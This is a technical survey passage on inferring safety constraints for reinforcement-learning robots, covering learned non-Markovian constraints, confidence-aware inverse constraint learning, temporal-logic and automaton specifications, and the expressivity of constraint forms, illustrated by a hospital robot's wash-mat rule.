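In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints*, Low and Kumar (2024) learn such rules from trajectories labelled safe or unsafe. They count a run as unsafe if any segment of it is unsafe. The wash-mat rule fits this definition, because every run that breaks it contains a segment that goes from the mud to the ward without passing the mat. A rule that the robot must visit its charging station at some point in each run does not fit, because a run in which the robot charges late obeys the rule even though the earlier part of that run,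 taken alone, breaks it.

Their safety model is a recurrent neural network, which reads the run one step at a time and keeps a summary $h_t$ of what came before. At each step it estimates the probability that the step is safe ($\psi_t = 1$), and the probability that the whole run is safe is the product

$$P(\tau \text{ is safe}) = \prod_t P(\psi_t = 1 \mid s_t, h_t, a_t).$$

This resembles the product Anwar and colleagues use, except that each factor depends on the history. Suppose the network outputs 0.01 for entering the ward when the summary records unwashed mud, and 0.99 for every other step. The first run then scores $0.99^6 \approx 0.94$ and the second $0.99^5 \times 0.01 \approx 0.01$.

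The policy also receives $h_t$, because a policy without memory would choose its next move from the corridor with the same probabilities whether or not the wheels were muddy. If it visited both the yard and the ward, it would sometimes go straight from one to the other, so it could obey the rule only by never visiting one of them.

Low and Kumar train the policy to earn as much reward as possible while keeping the proportion of safe runs at or above a target $d$. The algorithm estimates future reward and future safety separately and combines them using a weight $\lambda$, which it adjusts during training. To make this adjustment easier, they replace the average probability of safety with a stricter measure based on the average logarithm of that probability. If 95 runs in 100 have a safety probability of 1 and the other five have 0.01, the average is 0.95, which meets a target of 0.9. The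 stricter measure gives 0.79, which misses the target, so the algorithm would increase the weight on safety.

They tested the method on nine simulated tasks:

| Tasks | Rule |
|---|---|
| Three legged robots moving forward | The moving average of a velocity stays below a limit (over 50 steps for one robot) |
| A ball and a car moving in circles | The agent is outside a safety zone for at most 15% of the last 20 steps |
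| A ball and a car moving forward | The same limit on leaving the zone, together with a speed limit |
| Navigation | The agent spends at most one step of the run in a dangerous zone |
| Air conditioning | The server room is not too hot for two or more steps in a row |

For each task, Low and Kumar collected about 400,000 trajectories from an agent learning without any constraint. A script with access to the rule labelled these trajectories and segments of them. The trained safety models classified 97–99% of trajectories correctly. The target was for 90% of runs to obey the rule. Low and Kumar checked this against the true rule, using 100 test runs at each evaluation and ten training seeds. Checking against the true rule matters because a policy could score well by exploiting the safety model's mistakes.

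In the seven tasks with robots, balls and cars, the method learned policies that Low and Kumar describe as safe and of good quality. An unconstrained agent earned more reward but was unsafe. A version that used the original average instead of the stricter measure missed the safety target in all seven tasks. Another version, which kept the safety model but gave the policy no access to the history, performed decently on almost all the tasks but did worse on two of the legged robots and on the car driving in circles.

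This last result suggests that the tasks require little memory. A robot that always walks slowly will keep its average speed low without remembering its earlier speeds. None of the nine rules requires one event to happen before another, so the experiments do not test rules like the wash-mat rule. Low and Kumar compared the method only with variants of itself, because they knew of no existing algorithm for unknown constraints of this kind.

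### Where the unsafe runs come from

Low and Kumar argue that recognising an unsafe pattern in a recording is often easier than demonstrating expert behaviour. A nurse may not know how to steer the robot but can see that it has brought mud into the ward. However, the method needs examples of both safe and unsafe runs, because demonstrations contain only safe ones, and a model trained on these alone could label every run safe and make no errors on its training data.

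Collecting unsafe runs is harmless in a simulator, but a real robot would have to bring mud into the ward repeatedly. Labelling 400,000 runs by hand would take about 1,100 hours at ten seconds each. A script is faster, but whoever writes it must already know the rule and could use the script directly to check the robot's behaviour.

Even without labels, the expert's detour to the mat is evidence of a rule, because going straight from the mud to the ward would be shorter. But a run that visits the mat before the mud is just as long as the demonstrated one, so a method that searches only for better runs, such as that of Zhang and colleagues, would have no basis for classifying that run as unsafe.

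The maximum entropy model can use this kind of evidence because it assigns equal probability to runs with equal reward. If the robot could choose freely between the two orders, ten demonstrations that all put the mud first would have a probability of one in 1,024. But there are many more possible rules about whole runs than about state-action pairs. The six state-action pairs allow only 64 forbidden sets. If the robot can make up to four trips to the mud or the mat before entering the ward, there are 31 possible runs and over two billion ways to divide them into allowed and forbidden ones. As with forbidden sets, banning everything the expert did not do gives the closest fit.

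### A constraint at a chosen level of confidence

With few demonstrations, a learner cannot be sure whether an unfamiliar trajectory is unsafe or merely missing from the data. In *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Subramanian and colleagues let the user choose how cautious the learner should be. They interpret a trajectory's score $\phi(\tau)$ as the proportion of people who would judge it safe, and represent uncertainty about this proportion with a beta distribution, which covers numbers between 0 and 1. The distribution's two parameters, each minus 1, act as counts of evidence for and against the trajectory being safe.

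The user sets a confidence level, such as 90%. The method then uses the value that the true proportion exceeds with 90% probability, which is the 10% quantile of the distribution. If a run has two units of evidence in its favour and none against, this value is 0.46. With eight units, it rises to 0.77. At 50% confidence, two units would give 0.79. A higher confidence level therefore produces a stricter constraint, and more demonstrations allow a looser one.

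A neural network produces the counts. It compares the run with each demonstration separately and outputs two numbers between 0 and 1 for how much that demonstration adds to the evidence for and against. The method replaces the trajectory's score in the maximum entropy likelihood with the quantile. It needs no labels because it contrasts the demonstrations with the policy's own runs.

Whether this method can represent the wash-mat rule depends on how the network processes a run. Subramanian and colleagues make the comparisons with transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer can distinguish the two orders if its input includes the position of each step, as it usually does. Liu and colleagues, whose survey shares three authors with the original paper, instead describe the network as combining a signal from each state-action pair in a deep set, whose output does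 not depend on the order of its inputs. A deep set could learn the hard energy rule by adding up the energy used and applying a threshold, but it would give both wash-mat runs the same score unless the state recorded the time or the condition of the wheels.

The experiments do not settle this, because every constraint in them was a threshold on a single variable. Five simulated robots had to stay on one side of a line, and a simulated car had to keep at least 20 metres from other vehicles or stay below 40 metres per second. With the confidence level at 70%, the share of runs that broke the constraint fell below 30% for all the robots except one balancing a pendulum. On a walking robot, raising the confidence level from 30% to 90% reduced both violations and reward.

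Confidence levels and violation rates measure different things, although Subramanian and colleagues take violation rates below 30% as agreeing with 70% confidence. The confidence level is the probability that the inferred constraint is at least as strict as the true one. The violation rate also depends on how well the policy obeys the inferred constraint and how often its runs come near the limit. Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot guarantee that a policy will never break the true constraint.

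The method can also indicate whether there are enough demonstrations. The user specifies a minimum reward as well as a confidence level. If the policy earns less than the minimum, the user collects more demonstrations and infers a looser constraint. For the walking robot at 80% confidence, policies trained on 100, 200 and 300 demonstrations all had violation rates below 20%, and the reward rose with the number of demonstrations. More demonstrations also make the method slower, because it compares every run of the policy with each of them. The experiments with simulated robots took an average of 80 hours on a machine with two high-end graphics processors.

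### Which step was at fault

A label for an entire run does not show which step made it unsafe. Finding that step is called credit assignment. If the second wash-mat run is labelled unsafe, the cause could be crossing the mud, visiting the mat too early or entering the ward. Low and Kumar's network multiplies one probability per step, but a label for the whole run constrains only the product. The network would fit that label equally well if it gave the low probability to crossing the mud. It might then classify every run through the yard as unsafe, including those in which the robot washes its wheels afterwards.

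Labels for segments reduce this ambiguity. A run of six steps has 21 segments, counting the run itself. In the second run, eight of these are unsafe, and the shortest has two steps, leaving the mud and entering the ward. All the segments that end before the ward are safe, so mud alone cannot explain the unsafe labels. Once the safety model has learned this, the estimate of future safety also reflects it at earlier decisions. In the corridor with muddy wheels, going to the ward gets a low value and going to the mat gets a high one.

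Methods that use only demonstrations have no such labels. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, point out two problems with scoring a run by multiplying the scores of its steps. After one unfamiliar step, the agent gets little credit for returning to safety. A large reward can also outweigh a step's low score. For example, a step with a score of 0.5 halves the weight of a run, but if it adds 3 units of reward, the weight still ends up about ten times higher.

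Their alternative estimates the value of each action separately. The agent earns the task's reward in states that resemble the demonstrations and a penalty in other states, so an action that leads back to familiar states has a higher value than one that leads further away. This makes recovering from a mistake easier to learn, but whether a state counts as safe does not depend on the states before it. Every state in the second wash-mat run also appears in the first, so an agent that had seen only correct demonstrations would receive no penalty for entering the ward with muddy wheels.

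## Rules about order and time

A learner must be able to represent a rule about order before it can infer one. The recurrent network of Low and Kumar stores the relevant history as a list of numbers that people can't interpret. Temporal logic expresses the same kind of rule as a short formula, and a finite automaton as a small table of memory states. Once the memory is part of the state, the rule becomes an ordinary forbidden set. Finding the right formula or automaton is much harder, because the learner does not know which facts about the past matter.

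### Always, eventually and until

Temporal logic starts from propositions, which are statements that are true or false at each step of a run. The delivery robot needs three: *mud* is true while it is in the muddy yard, *mat* while it is on the wash mat, and *ward* while it is in the ward. The symbols ∧ (and), ∨ (or), ¬ (not) and → (if, then) combine propositions about a single step. Linear temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977, adds operators for the rest of the run:

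- $\Box\varphi$, "always $\varphi$", holds at a step if $\varphi$ holds then and at every later step.
- $\Diamond\varphi$, "eventually $\varphi$", holds if $\varphi$ holds then or at some later step.
- $\varphi\,\mathcal{U}\,\psi$, "$\varphi$ until $\psi$", holds if $\psi$ holds then or at some later step, and $\varphi$ holds at every step before that.

A run satisfies a formula if the formula holds at the first step. The formula $\Box\neg\text{mud}$ expresses the ban on mud, and $\neg\text{ward}\;\mathcal{U}\;\text{mat}$ keeps the robot out of the ward until it has been on the mat.

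The second formula is not yet the wash-mat rule, because a run that visits the mat before the mud satisfies it. The requirement has to start again each time the robot crosses mud:

$$\Box\bigl(\text{mud} \rightarrow (\neg\text{ward}\;\mathcal{U}\;\text{mat})\bigr).$$

This formula is slightly too strict. "Until" requires the robot to reach the mat at some point, so a robot that breaks down in the yard would violate the rule without ever entering the ward. The "release" operator avoids this. $\varphi\,\mathcal{R}\,\psi$ holds if $\psi$ holds up to and including the first step at which $\varphi$ holds, or to the end of the run if $\varphi$ never does. The wash-mat rule is then

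$$\Box\bigl(\text{mud} \rightarrow (\text{mat}\;\mathcal{R}\;\neg\text{ward})\bigr).$$

### An automaton for the wash-mat rule

A finite automaton checks a run against a rule one step at a time. It has a finite number of memory states, including a starting state, and a table that gives the next memory state for each combination of current memory state and true propositions. Some memory states are accepting, and the run obeys the rule if the automaton finishes in one of them.

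The wash-mat rule needs three memory states. The automaton starts in "clean", and both "clean" and "muddy" are accepting.

| Memory | Robot reaches mud | Robot reaches mat | Robot reaches ward | Robot reaches corridor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Muddy | Clean | Clean | Clean |
| Muddy | Muddy | Clean | Broken | Muddy |
| Broken | Broken | Broken | Broken | Broken |

If the robot visits the corridor, mud, corridor, mat, corridor and ward, the memory goes through clean, muddy, muddy, clean, clean and clean. If it visits the mat before the mud, the memory goes through clean, clean, clean, muddy, muddy and broken.

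Every formula of linear temporal logic over finite runs has an automaton that accepts exactly the runs that satisfy it, although a long formula may need a very large automaton. Automata can also express rules that these formulas cannot, such as requiring the robot to cross the mat an even number of times.

### Adding the memory to the state

The product construction pairs each place $s$ with a memory state $q$. If $L(s')$ is the set of propositions that are true in $s'$ and $\delta$ is the automaton's table, the transition probabilities are

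$$P\bigl((s',q') \mid (s,q),a\bigr) = \begin{cases} P(s' \mid s,a) & \text{if } q' = \delta(q, L(s')),\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The next pair depends only on the current pair and the action, so the result is again a Markov decision process. The trajectory constraint has become a forbidden set:

$$C = \{((s,q),a) \mid q = \text{broken}\}.$$

As with any forbidden set, the ban extends to actions that lead into the set. It removes the action "enter the ward" from the state (corridor, muddy) but leaves it in (corridor, clean). Without the memory, these would be the same state. No single step violates a rule that the robot must charge at some point, so the forbidden set instead contains the action of ending the run while the memory is "not yet charged".

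With $n$ places and $m$ memory states, the product has $n \times m$ states. The corridor, yard, mat and ward with three memory states give 12, but the robot can reach only six of them if it starts in the corridor and stops in the ward. A map with 1,000 squares and the same memory would need 3,000 states. Adding $k$ independent yes-or-no memories makes the state space up to $2^k$ times as large, so a map with 1,000 squares and ten such memories would have up to about a million states. Using a separate state for every possible history would take far more, since a robot with four possible moves has over a trillion histories after 20 steps.

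Building the product requires knowing the automaton. In *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019) point out that a learner cannot know in advance which part of the history to keep, because that depends on the rule it is trying to infer. The learner therefore has to compare candidate rules, each with its own memory.

### Scoring a rule against random behaviour

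Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, define a specification as a set of acceptable trajectories of fixed length, and calculate how probable each candidate is given the demonstrations. Their score depends on two numbers: the share $p$ of the $N$ demonstrations that satisfy the candidate, and the probability $p_0$ that an agent acting at random would satisfy it. If $p \ge p_0$, the posterior probability is approximately proportional to

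$$\exp\left(N\left[p \ln\frac{p}{p_0} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-p_0}\right]\right),$$

and otherwise it is zero. The expression in square brackets is the KL divergence between two yes-or-no distributions.

Suppose a robot moving at random would obey the wash-mat rule in half its runs. If ten demonstrations all obey the rule, it is 1,024 times as probable as no rule. With the same data, a rule that random runs obey 90% of the time is only 2.9 times as probable as no rule. If one of the ten demonstrations breaks the wash-mat rule, that rule is still about 40 times as probable as no rule, whereas a single violation would eliminate it in Scobee and Sastry's method.

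As with forbidden sets, a formula that accepted only the demonstrations would score highest, so the learner considers only formulas from a fixed grammar. In the experiment, the grammar produced 930 candidates from four propositions about coloured tiles. The robot started with the rules that it had to reach a charging tile and avoid lava. The five demonstrations were meant to teach it that after stepping in water it had to cross a drying tile before charging. This is the wash-mat rule with water in place of mud, the drying tile in place of the mat and the charging tile in place of the ward.

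Calculating $p_0$ is the slow part, at about 0.4 seconds per formula. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues do fewer of these calculations by using the logical relations between formulas. If one formula implies another and both fit the same demonstrations, the stricter one scores at least as well, so the search can skip the looser one. The search calculated $p_0$ for 172 of the 930 candidates, took about 95 seconds and found exactly the intended rule.

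### Chance events and long runs

This score comes from the ordinary maximum entropy model, which treats an agent as if it could foresee chance events. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia replace it with the causal version. The agent gets a fixed reward at the end of a run only if the run satisfies the specification. Like the method of McPherson and colleagues, theirs works backwards from the end to calculate how likely the agent is to choose each action, but each state is now a complete history. With four actions, two possible outcomes for each action and ten steps, the tree of histories has over a billion branches.

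Most of these branches are redundant. Once a robot has entered the ward with muddy wheels, nothing it does later can undo the violation, so the subtree that follows can shrink to one node. Two histories that lead to the same place at the same time with equally muddy wheels have the same possible futures, so they can share a node. The result is a decision diagram whose size grows at most in proportion to the length of the run, and the method's running time is polynomial instead of exponential. The method can build the diagram piece by piece without constructing the full tree.

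Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia tested the method on an 8-by-8 grid where the agent slipped to the left with probability 1/32. They used six unlabelled demonstrations of the task with water and lava. One demonstration failed because the agent kept slipping and ran out of time to dry off. The table compares each candidate's log-likelihood with that of purely random behaviour.

| Candidate rule | Relative log-likelihood |
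|---|---|
| Avoid lava | −22 |
| Eventually charge | 5 |
| Do not charge while wet | −10 |
| Avoid lava and eventually charge | 4 |
| Avoid lava and do not charge while wet | −2 |
| Eventually charge, but not while wet | 15 |
| All three | 27 |

The true rule makes the demonstrations about 160,000 times as probable as the next-best candidate does, despite the failed run. Two of its three parts score worse alone than random behaviour does, so a search that adds one rule at a time, like Scobee and Sastry's, could easily reject them. However, the researchers chose these few candidates by hand, and they leave open how to propose candidates and what prior probability to give each one.

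### Searching through automata

*Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to search for candidate specifications among all finite automata over a few propositions. This set is infinite, and a small change to an automaton can completely change which runs it accepts, so the search has no gradient to follow. The paper's algorithm, DISS, breaks the search into a series of easier problems, each of which is to find a small automaton that agrees with some labelled runs.

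DISS guesses the labels itself. Suppose the current automaton accepts every run that reaches the ward. The demonstrated detour from the mud to the mat is then surprising, meaning that it has a low probability under the model. DISS finds the step where a change would reduce the surprise most and generates a run that departs from the demonstration there, for example by going straight to the ward. It labels this run unacceptable and searches for an automaton that rejects it, favouring small automata that make the demonstrations unsurprising. It occasionally returns to earlier sets of labels in case a guess was wrong.

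In one experiment, DISS was given the rules that the agent had to charge and avoid lava, along with one incomplete demonstration. It found a probable automaton in fewer than six iterations. In another, it had to learn the whole task from two complete demonstrations, and the largest improvement came at the fifteenth iteration, when it learned that a run cannot recover from touching lava. Both automata required a wet agent to dry off before charging. The searches took 353 and 542 seconds. DISS found probable automata in far fewer iterations than a method that tried automata in order of size, but in the second experiment that method took 617 seconds, only 75 more than DISS.

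The learned automata still differed from the true one in some details. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues attribute much of this to the grid, where the differences hardly affected what an agent would do. The researchers also made the search easier by removing blank tiles from the labelled runs and merging repeated colours, which favours automata that do not count.

### When the propositions are only partly known

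For a robot arm, someone has to define what a proposition such as "at the cup" means in terms of the arm's joints. In *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020) learn the temporal logic formula together with the regions where its propositions are true. The designer supplies the number of propositions and the kind of shape for each region, such as a box. The KKT conditions then help locate the regions' boundaries, as they do for constraints on features.

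To find the formula, the method starts with the smallest size and proposes a formula that all the demonstrations satisfy. It then looks for a trajectory that satisfies this formula at a cost below $1/(1+\delta)$ times the demonstration's, where $\delta$ is again the bound on the demonstrator's suboptimality. Such a trajectory must violate the true formula, so the method adds it as a counterexample and proposes another formula. If the search for counterexamples is complete and the true formula is in the grammar, this loop returns a shortest formula that explains the demonstrations.

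An ordering rule can be inferred only from demonstrations where breaking it would have been more efficient. In a test by Chou and colleagues, a point robot had to visit a mug, then a coffee machine, then a goal. In one environment, the shortest route visited the coffee machine before the goal anyway, and the method did not learn that part of the order. It learned the full rule after they added a demonstration from a second environment, where the robot had to double back to the coffee machine. The wash-mat rule has the same problem in a corridor where both orders are equally long. The hospital would need demonstrations from a building where visiting the mat first would be shorter.

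In a larger test, an arm with seven joints had to press a tap button, grasp a cup and take it to a customer while keeping it upright. Two people's demonstrations in virtual reality were enough, even with $\delta = 0.7$, so that only trajectories with less than about 59% of a demonstration's cost counted as evidence. The method started with rough estimates of the regions and needed three rounds of 30 minutes each. The first two formulas did not specify whether the button or the cup came first, but the third was correct and left out two irrelevant propositions. With a simulated quadrotor, the method took 44 minutes to recover the formula, the regions and the weights of the cost function from four demonstrations. With only one demonstration, it mistook the building that the quadrotor had to avoid for a region that the quadrotor had to visit.

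### Inverse logic-constraint learning

*ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) returns to the usual setting of constraint inference, in which the reward is known and the constraint is not. Its propositions each compare a single component of the state with a threshold, such as "the nearest red region is more than 0.2 away". The method infers both the thresholds and the structure of the formula, and the designer does not supply a template for the structure.

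ILCL adapts a two-player game that Kim and colleagues used for constraints on single steps. One player looks for a formula that the demonstrations satisfy and the learner's earlier policies violate. The other trains a new policy to earn as much reward as possible while satisfying that formula. If $\Xi$ contains runs of all the policies so far, the score of a formula is

$$F(\varphi) = \frac{1}{|\Xi|}\sum_{\tau \in \Xi} \mathbb{1}[\tau \text{ violates } \varphi] \;\times\; \prod_{\tau \in \mathcal{D}} \mathbb{1}[\tau \text{ satisfies } \varphi].$$

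Suppose the robot has to collect a parcel from the muddy yard and take it to the ward. The first policy goes straight from the yard to the ward. All its runs violate $\Box\neg\text{mud}$, but this formula scores 0 because the demonstrations also cross mud. $\Diamond\text{mat}$ scores 1, so the next policy visits the mat. If it does this before collecting the parcel, half of the pooled runs satisfy $\Diamond\text{mat}$ and its score drops to 0.5, while the wash-mat rule scores 1. If the policy visits the mat after the mud, as the expert does, its runs satisfy both formulas. Both then score 0.5, so the scores don't favor switching to the correct rule.

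ILCL searches for formulas with a genetic algorithm, representing each formula as a tree with operators at the branches and thresholds at the leaves. It starts with simple formulas that apply one temporal operator to one or two thresholds. For a state with $\kappa$ components there are $6\kappa + 8\kappa^2$ of these, or 860 for ten components, so ILCL uses only some of them and adds random larger trees. It then repeatedly selects high-scoring trees and makes new ones by swapping branches between two trees, replacing or deleting a node, or inserting an operator. A separate optimisation chooses the thresholds for every candidate.

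The selection subtracts a penalty proportional to $(v-2)^2$, where $v$ is the number of nodes in the tree. $\Diamond\text{mat}$ has two nodes, so its penalty is zero. The wash-mat rule has six if each proposition or its negation counts as one, so its penalty is 16 times the constant of proportionality. Each search stops when a formula accepts all the demonstrations and rejects all the other runs, or after four or five generations.

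**Training a policy under a formula.** ILCL converts the formula into an automaton and trains the policy on the product, so the policy receives the current memory state as input. Whether a run violates the formula may be clear only at the end, and a yes-or-no answer gives little guidance. The cost therefore also depends on the formula's robustness, a number that is positive when a run satisfies the formula and negative when it does not. For a speed limit of 5 km/h, a run that reaches 7 km/h has a robustness of −2 and one that reaches 5.1 km/h has a robustness of −0.1, so the first run gets a higher cost.

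ILCL then turns the cost of whole runs into a cost for each step. Each combination of place, memory and action receives the average cost of the recorded runs in which it occurs. If ten runs cross the mud and four of them go on to enter the ward with muddy wheels, at a cost of 1 each, then crossing mud costs 0.4, entering the ward with muddy wheels costs 1, and entering it with clean wheels costs 0. Harmless steps therefore have some cost at first, but it falls as the policy produces fewer bad runs. A Lagrange multiplier weighs these costs against the reward, as in other methods for cumulative constraints.

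The game converges in theory, but Cho and colleagues found that it often ends with a suboptimal formula when the number of rounds is limited. They therefore compare the policies from all rounds and return the formula whose policy chooses actions closest to the expert's.

**Tasks and baselines.** They tested ILCL on four simulated tasks and then asked whether the learned formulas still worked in changed environments.

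| Task | True rule | Demonstrations | Change in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation A | Always avoid red, and avoid blue until reaching green | 20 | Larger area with regions in new places |
| Navigation B | Visit red, green and blue in that order | 20 | The same |
| Wiping | Press on the surface between two points and avoid contact elsewhere | 100 | Wavy surfaces |
| Inserting a peg | Keep the peg touching the hole once it tilts far enough, and touching the gripper until it is in | 100 | Holes tilted by 45° or 90° instead of at most 10° |

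Three of the five baselines infer constraints on single steps, including the methods of Anwar and colleagues and of Kim and colleagues. The other two are inverse reinforcement learning methods that divide a task into stages. All the methods received the features that the true rule depends on, so the experiments do not test whether ILCL could pick out those features from many irrelevant measurements.

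ILCL had the lowest violation rate in every training environment and earned rewards close to the expert's, although up to 32.5% of its runs on Navigation A still broke the rule. In the changed environments, every baseline broke the rule in more than 85.9% of runs, except one that did better on wiping, often because it got stuck at the start.

ILCL's violation rate when inserting a peg into the more steeply tilted holes was 63.3%. Cho and colleagues give two reasons for this. First, a run counts as a violation even if it breaks the rule slightly at a single step, and the measured violations were small. Second, the Lagrange multiplier softens the constraint, so the policy can trade some violations for reward.

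A separate check suggests that the formula was the smaller part of the problem. Using one learned formula per task, the researchers measured how often runs that obeyed the formula still broke the true rule. The rates were 1.3% on Navigation A, 18.5% on Navigation B, 0% on wiping and 11.2% on the peg task. These formulas were selected examples, so other training runs may have produced worse ones.

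A real robot arm also inserted pegs into holes tilted by −25°, 60° and 90°, using a formula learned in simulation. It needed four hours of further training for each hole, and the paper reports no success rate for this experiment.

### What a readable rule requires

People can inspect a formula in a way that they cannot inspect a neural network, but this takes some skill. For Navigation B, ILCL learned

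$$(\Diamond\text{blue}\;\mathcal{U}\;\text{green})\;\mathcal{U}\;\text{red},$$

where each colour stands for being close enough to that region. Few readers would recognise this as "visit red, then green, then blue". A careful one would also find a loophole, because a run that starts on red satisfies the formula at once and need not visit the other two.

Formulas are also easy to combine. A run that satisfies $\varphi_1 \wedge \varphi_2$ satisfies both rules in any environment, whereas adding two rewards can let one outweigh the other. Even a reward for a single task can fail when the environment changes. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues learned a reward for reaching a charging tile without touching lava, and an agent with a discount factor of 0.69 behaved correctly. After they removed one charging tile from the grid, the agent went through the lava under the same reward. That run violates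 the formula $\Box\neg\text{lava} \wedge \Diamond\text{charge}$ on either grid. Combined rules can still conflict, so a designer has to check that some run satisfies all of them.

A narrower grammar makes the search faster but may exclude the true rule. *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2019) allows only three patterns: something always holds, a subtask eventually happens, or one subtask happens before another. With propositions for the three places, these patterns cannot express the wash-mat rule. They can require mud before mat and mat before ward, but a robot that goes back through the mud after washing its wheels would still comply.

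Their grammar suits simpler tasks such as setting a table, where a large plate goes down before a small one and the small one before a bowl. From 71 demonstrations by six people, one version of the method ranked the true rule among its five best candidates. Another version added a rule that the fork must come before the spoon, because people had placed the fork first in all but four demonstrations. In a simulated navigation task, inference took 10 minutes with five demonstrations and 90 minutes with fifty. An earlier method with a less restricted grammar took 33 minutes to find formulas with three clauses and had not finished after 24 hours when searching for formulas with five.

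A search over formulas cannot find a rule that depends on a missing proposition. If the hospital's robot cannot distinguish the wash mat from an ordinary doormat, no formula can either, and the robot may cross the doormat and enter the ward with muddy wheels.

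## What each form can express

In the hospital example, a forbidden set can prohibit entering a muddy square but cannot limit the average amount of dirt. A budget on dirt cannot enforce the wash-mat rule. To compare the forms in general, we need to define when one form covers another.

Let an environment $E$ consist of the states, the actions, the transition probabilities, the starting distribution and the feature map. Within $E$, each constraint permits some policies and rules out the rest. Write $\mathcal{P}_X(E)$ for the collection of all sets of policies that constraints of form $X$ can permit. Form $X$ expresses at least as much as form $Y$ if

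$$\mathcal{P}_X(E) \supseteq \mathcal{P}_Y(E) \quad \text{for every environment } E.$$

Form $X$ is at least as expressive as form $Y$ if, for every constraint of form $Y$, some constraint of form $X$ permits exactly the same set of policies. The policies may use memory and choose actions randomly. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) defines expressivity in the same way for objectives, but compares rankings of policies instead of permitted sets.

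The comparison holds the environment fixed, so its result depends on what the state and features contain. It also allows a different constraint for each environment, so it does not measure how well a constraint transfers to another hospital.

### Which forms include which

Every feature constraint is a forbidden set of state-action pairs. Feature constraints can express every forbidden set only if the features distinguish all state-action pairs. For example, if each pair has its own indicator feature, the designer can forbid any set by banning the indicators of its members. If two pairs have identical feature values, a feature constraint cannot forbid one without forbidding the other.

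A forbidden set can also be written as a cumulative constraint with a budget of zero, provided that no cost is negative and $\gamma$ is above zero. If passing over the wash mat had a cost of −1, each pass would cancel the cost of a trip through the mud, and the robot could cross the mud as often as it washed its wheels.

Some budgets cannot be expressed as forbidden sets. For example, a budget of 2 units of dirt permits a robot that takes the grass route on half its runs, but not one that takes it every time. A forbidden set that permits the first robot cannot contain any step of the grass route, so it permits the second robot too.

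Every cumulative constraint can be written as a trajectory constraint whose cost is the discounted sum of the step costs, provided that sum is finite. It is finite when runs end, or when costs are bounded and $\gamma$ is below 1. Some trajectory constraints cannot be written as cumulative constraints. For example, no choice of step costs and budget can reproduce the wash-mat rule.

A temporal logic formula is also a trajectory constraint, with a cost of 1 for each run that violates the formula and a budget of zero. Formulas and cumulative constraints can each express things the other cannot. A formula can express the wash-mat rule but not an average of 2 units of dirt, and a cumulative constraint can express the average but not the rule.

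This order depends on what the state records. If the state recorded the whole history of a run of limited length, the designer could assign the entire trajectory cost to the last step, so every trajectory constraint could be written as a cumulative one. An automaton does the same for a particular rule by adding only the memory that the rule needs.

Researchers who work with known constraints also use other forms. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven formulations, most of which are variants of the ones here. For example, a limit on the cost of each step that must hold with certainty is a forbidden set containing every pair whose cost exceeds the limit. If the limit changes over time, as when a hospital lowers the speed limit during visiting hours, it is a forbidden set only if the state records the time. A limit on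 a run's total cost that must hold with certainty is a trajectory constraint, like the hard version of the energy rule.

The table gives an example of what each form can and cannot express when the robot's state is its position. All the forms also need a model or simulator of the environment, and most learning methods need the reward too.

| Form | What the designer must know beforehand | A requirement it captures | A requirement it misses |
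|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden set | The states and actions | Never drive onto this square | Pick up at most 2 units of dirt per run on average |
| Feature constraint | Features that record what matters | Never cross mud, on any map | Cross this muddy square but not that one, if their features are identical |
| Cumulative constraint | The budget or the scale of the costs | Pick up at most 2 units of dirt per run on average | After mud, pass over the mat before entering the ward |
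| Temporal logic formula | The propositions and a grammar | After mud, pass over the mat before entering the ward | Pick up at most 2 units of dirt per run on average |
| Trajectory constraint | Where runs begin and end, and a family of functions of whole runs | Cross mud in at most 5% of runs | Average at most 10 units of dirt over the worst 5% of runs |

### The probability of a bad run

A limit on the probability of a bad run is a trajectory constraint, even though it concerns many runs at once. Like the probabilistic version of the energy rule, it assigns a cost of 1 to each bad run and 0 to any other. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use this kind of cost to keep a robot in a safe set throughout a run with probability at least $1-\delta$. They point out that such a probability constraint is not equivalent to a limit on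 expected cumulative cost.

Suppose the hospital allows the robot to cross mud in at most 5% of its runs. Robot A makes two trips through the mud in 4% of its runs, and robot B makes one trip in 8% of its runs. Both average 0.08 trips per run, and every trip consists of the same steps, so without discounting they have the same expected total cost, whatever the step costs are. But only robot A obeys the rule.

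A designer can still use a cumulative constraint as a stricter substitute. The probability of at least one crossing is never greater than the expected number of crossings, so any robot that stays within a budget of 0.05 expected crossings per run also obeys the rule. But this budget excludes robot A, which is within the 5% limit. Wachi and colleagues call such a substitute a conservative approximation. They show that two of their seven formulations can express the other five, either exactly or by a conservative approximation.

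Recording whether the robot has already crossed mud in the current run would make the substitute unnecessary. Only the first crossing would then have a cost, and a budget of 0.05 would express the rule exactly.

The learner can also train on the trajectory cost directly. Mestres and colleagues give a formula that uses the cost of the whole trajectory to improve a policy, without dividing that cost among the steps. They trained controllers for a humanoid robot and a small drone this way, although the experiments did not meet all the assumptions of their safety guarantee.

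### The average of the worst runs

A hospital that also cares how bad the bad runs are could limit the average amount of dirt over the worst 5% of runs, a measure known as conditional value at risk (CVaR). For a policy whose runs pick up a random amount of dirt $X$, it equals

$$\mathrm{CVaR}(\pi) = \min_\nu \left\{ \nu + \frac{1}{0.05}\, \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\max(0,\, X-\nu)\right] \right\}.$$

For any fixed threshold $\nu$, the expression in braces is the expectation of an ordinary trajectory cost. But the best threshold is a percentile of the outcomes, so it differs from one policy to another and, as *Provably Efficient CVaR RL in Low-rank MDPs* (2023) notes, is unknown before planning.

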